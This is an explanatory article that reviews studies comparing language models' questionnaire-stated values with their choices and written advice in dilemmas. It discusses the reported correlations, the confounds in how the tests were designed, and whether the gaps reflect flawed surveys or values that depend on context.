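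The answers that a test allows can affect its results as much as the choice of model does. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models twice, once from the model's direct comparisons between two values and once from its choices between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. Allowing it to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the direct comparisons, and leaving those answers out of the ranking, raised the correlation to about 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

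The higher figure describes only the comparisons in which the model had a clear preference. Models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the direct comparisons. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 pairs to build a ranking from. The sharp drop when both tasks allow neutral answers may therefore reflect too little usable data as well as inconsistent values. A study that reported only one of the three versions could conclude that stated values predict choices well, poorly or not at all, depending on the version.

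### How much agreement to expect

People don't always act on their stated values either, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect correlation from models. *Knowing But Not Doing* provides a human benchmark. Its situations come from 3,000 Reddit posts that ask for advice. In one, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions that express the ten values in Schwartz's theory, and each question offered four of these actions. For this post, the options included insisting on being consulted about all future plans and reminding the other parent of family traditions.

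Respondents again answered by choosing an option. Ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered these questions and the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Forty-seven American participants who had passed the attention checks did the same, but each saw fewer situations. Questionnaire scores correlated with choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

The figure for models is slightly lower than the human figure, but each is a correlation across only ten values. Treating those values as an ordinary sample gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.30 to 0.83 for people and −0.39 to 0.79 for models. These intervals are wide enough that models could be much less consistent than people, or more consistent.

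The human figure also compares group averages, which can hide consistency within individuals. Suppose half of a group values achievement and always chooses the ambitious action, while the other half values tradition and always chooses the traditional one. Both values get the same average score on the questionnaire and in the choices, so the averages show no relationship between answers and choices, even though every person acted in line with their answers. A better benchmark would correlate each person's questionnaire scores with that person's own choices.

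Such a correlation could only be so high, because people also answer inconsistently. When participants saw five of the situations again with the options reordered, they repeated their choice 69.4% of the time. If a person wavers between two options, this rate means they choose their favorite about 81% of the time, so even perfect knowledge of their preferences would predict only that share of their choices. This noise largely cancels out in group averages, so it doesn't explain the 0.41. But a comparison of individuals would need the same correction for attenuation as Nair and Wang's correlations between short and long responses.

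The most informative result may be the similarity between people and models. Their average choices correlated at 0.99 and their average questionnaire scores at 0.91. If both groups show the same gap between questionnaire scores and choices, the test may have produced part of it. Insisting on being consulted about every plan is arguably poor advice in the bouncy castle dispute, so a respondent who values power might still reject it. If the actions written for some values are generally better advice than those written for others, all respondents will tend to favor the same values, whatever their questionnaire answers.

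### Written responses to situations

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared categorical answers with generated text about the same situations. They collected 4,941 requests for advice and removed any mention of values. For each request, a model chose whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of Schwartz's ten values. In a separate task, the model wrote the advice, and GPT-4.1 models judged which values the text supported or opposed. However, the prompt for the advice included definitions of the values.

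The table shows agreement on 500 requests, measured by an F1 score that gives equal weight to the three labels. In the reasoning version, the model wrote four steps before giving its advice.

| Model | Advice only | Reasoning, then advice | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

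The stated values predicted the advice better than chance, but not well, and reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Some of the mismatch is less serious than a reversed position, because the score treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral. A model that endorsed six values and wrote about three of them would count as inconsistent on the other three. On the full set of requests, GPT-4o's advice differed from its stated labels by an average total of about 3.4 steps per request, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step and to "discourage" is two. The advice can therefore have reversed the model's position on an average of at most 1.7 of the ten values. Errors by the judge also lower the agreement, since its labels had a kappa of only about 0.62 with human labels.

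Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also used generated text as the outcome in their value-conflict study of ten newer models. Each model wrote 1,440 responses to conflicts, but they compared only 180 of these with the model's 40 questionnaire ratings, because the others involve an assigned role, an urgent forced choice or a one-sided framing. The 180 responses come from 36 conflicts, each in five versions. In one conflict, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses, and the model has to say what the athlete should do and why.

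GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each of the two competing values. On 150 responses, the average correlation was 0.748 between its scores and those of three human annotators, and 0.760 among the annotators themselves. These responses came from six of the models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol, so the check doesn't directly cover the newest models.

The table below shows the main shifts. A positive number means a value scored higher, relative to the other nine, in the conflicts than in the questionnaire.

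| Value | Average shift | Models that moved this way | Competing values in the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 | Power, achievement |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 | Universalism, benevolence |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 | Power, achievement |
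| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism |

A value could fall and still rank high. In every model's responses to the conflicts, universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, still ranked second or third of the ten values, and power ranked last.

Even a consistent model's ranking of values can shift depending on which values are paired in the conflicts. Tradition is never paired with benevolence or universalism, so a model that ranks it in the middle could still favor it in most of its conflicts. Power is paired only with those two and would usually lose. But the pairings can't be the whole explanation, because benevolence and universalism are paired with the same two values and moved in opposite directions, as did tradition and conformity.

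The two tasks also used different questions. The questionnaire prompt told models to compare each portrait with their own operating principles and training, while the conflict prompt asked what other people should do. One of the tradition portraits describes a devoutly religious person. A model could reasonably say that it doesn't resemble this person and still advise someone to respect a family's religious customs.

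None of this isolates the effect of letting a model write its own answer. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) tests that effect by comparing multiple-choice and open-ended versions of value conflicts. According to Mahajan and colleagues' summary, models moved from "protective" values, such as harmlessness, toward "personal" values, such as user autonomy, when they no longer had to pick one of two options. A test that offers only two actions may therefore overstate how protective a model's written advice would be.

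### Comparing values and comparing models

Most of these studies test whether the values a model ranks highly in a survey are also the ones it favors in concrete situations. A company choosing between two models instead needs to know whether the model that scores higher on a value also behaves more in line with it. Suppose models A and B both rate benevolence above power and both usually give benevolent advice. The survey describes each model correctly, but if A scores higher on benevolence and B gives more benevolent advice, the survey ranks the two models in the wrong order.

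Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether differences between models' questionnaire scores match differences in the text they generate. The questionnaire covers behavioral tendencies, such as caution and wordiness, rather than moral values. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times, and the scores were highly repeatable. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of these responses.

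Across five traits, the average correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low average. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored as slightly less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but the raters found it much more guarded. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, and even its confidence interval included zero.

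Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar problem with attitudes that have more direct social consequences. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with how the models behaved in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, wrote advice on moral dilemmas, and chose neighborhoods from a list of 20 to recommend to Black and white users. None of the questionnaires predicted the matching behavior. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, so choosing the model with the less sexist questionnaire score could mean choosing the one that writes more stereotyped letters.

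### Is the survey wrong, or do values depend on context?

One explanation for these gaps is that surveys measure something other than the tendencies that guide a model's responses. Training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful and fair, and a question that names a value makes the approved answer easy to recognize. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) reports evidence for this from eight open-weight models. The study measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten responses to real user requests, with each response linked to particular values. For this measure, the models neither chose from a visible list nor generated their own text.

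The value rankings from two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking from the longer version had an average correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from the response probabilities, ranging from −0.08 to 0.72 across models. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire items to make the value less obvious, the models answered items about the same value less consistently. Some of the consistency that makes a questionnaire look reliable may therefore come from models recognizing what it measures.

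Song and colleagues also found that the questionnaire predicted people's reactions to these responses, since participants rated a response as more similar to their own thinking when its values matched their questionnaire scores. This makes it harder to dismiss the models' low correlation as a mismatch between two unrelated tests. But the participants judged responses instead of writing them, and judging is closer to answering a questionnaire than to behavior.

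The other explanation is that a model can reasonably favor different values in different situations. A sensible adviser might put privacy first when someone asks about a medical diagnosis and honesty first when someone asks about hiding a defect from a buyer. A single survey score can't show this difference, and the "depends" answers that Mahajan and colleagues recorded may sometimes be the most accurate. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that the models' choices varied in a regular pattern, with those about relationships and ethics forming one cluster and those about work, money and education forming another.

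A model with consistent values may respond differently to two situations if they differ in a relevant way. For example, it may recommend disclosing a secret that endangers someone but keeping one that doesn't. Its recommendation should not change just because the options are listed in a different order. Researchers can distinguish these cases by varying one detail at a time and by repeating each situation to measure random variation.

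Researchers can also check whether a model's value rankings in one set of situations predict its rankings in another. If the two sets of rankings correlate at 0.8 with each other but each correlates at only 0.3 with the survey rankings, the survey is the likely problem. If all three correlations are near 0.3 and random variation is small, the model's priorities probably depend on the situation.

The evidence suggests that both happen, depending on the model. Tim, in *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, built a value ranking for each model from its written responses to a public set of 43,960 questions, each of which pits two values against each other. In questions left out of the calculation, the ranking correctly predicted which value the model would favor 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. With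 3,302 values in the dataset, each appears in only about 27 questions on average, so some of the errors may come from values whose ranks were poorly estimated.

The models with high accuracy had similar priorities from one situation to another, so a survey that failed to predict their responses would be missing those stable priorities. The rankings also partly predicted the values that four of these models expressed in longer conversations, though that test covered only 20 pairs of values. For o4-mini, even a ranking built from its own written responses predicted its next response poorly, so a better survey might not be much more accurate.
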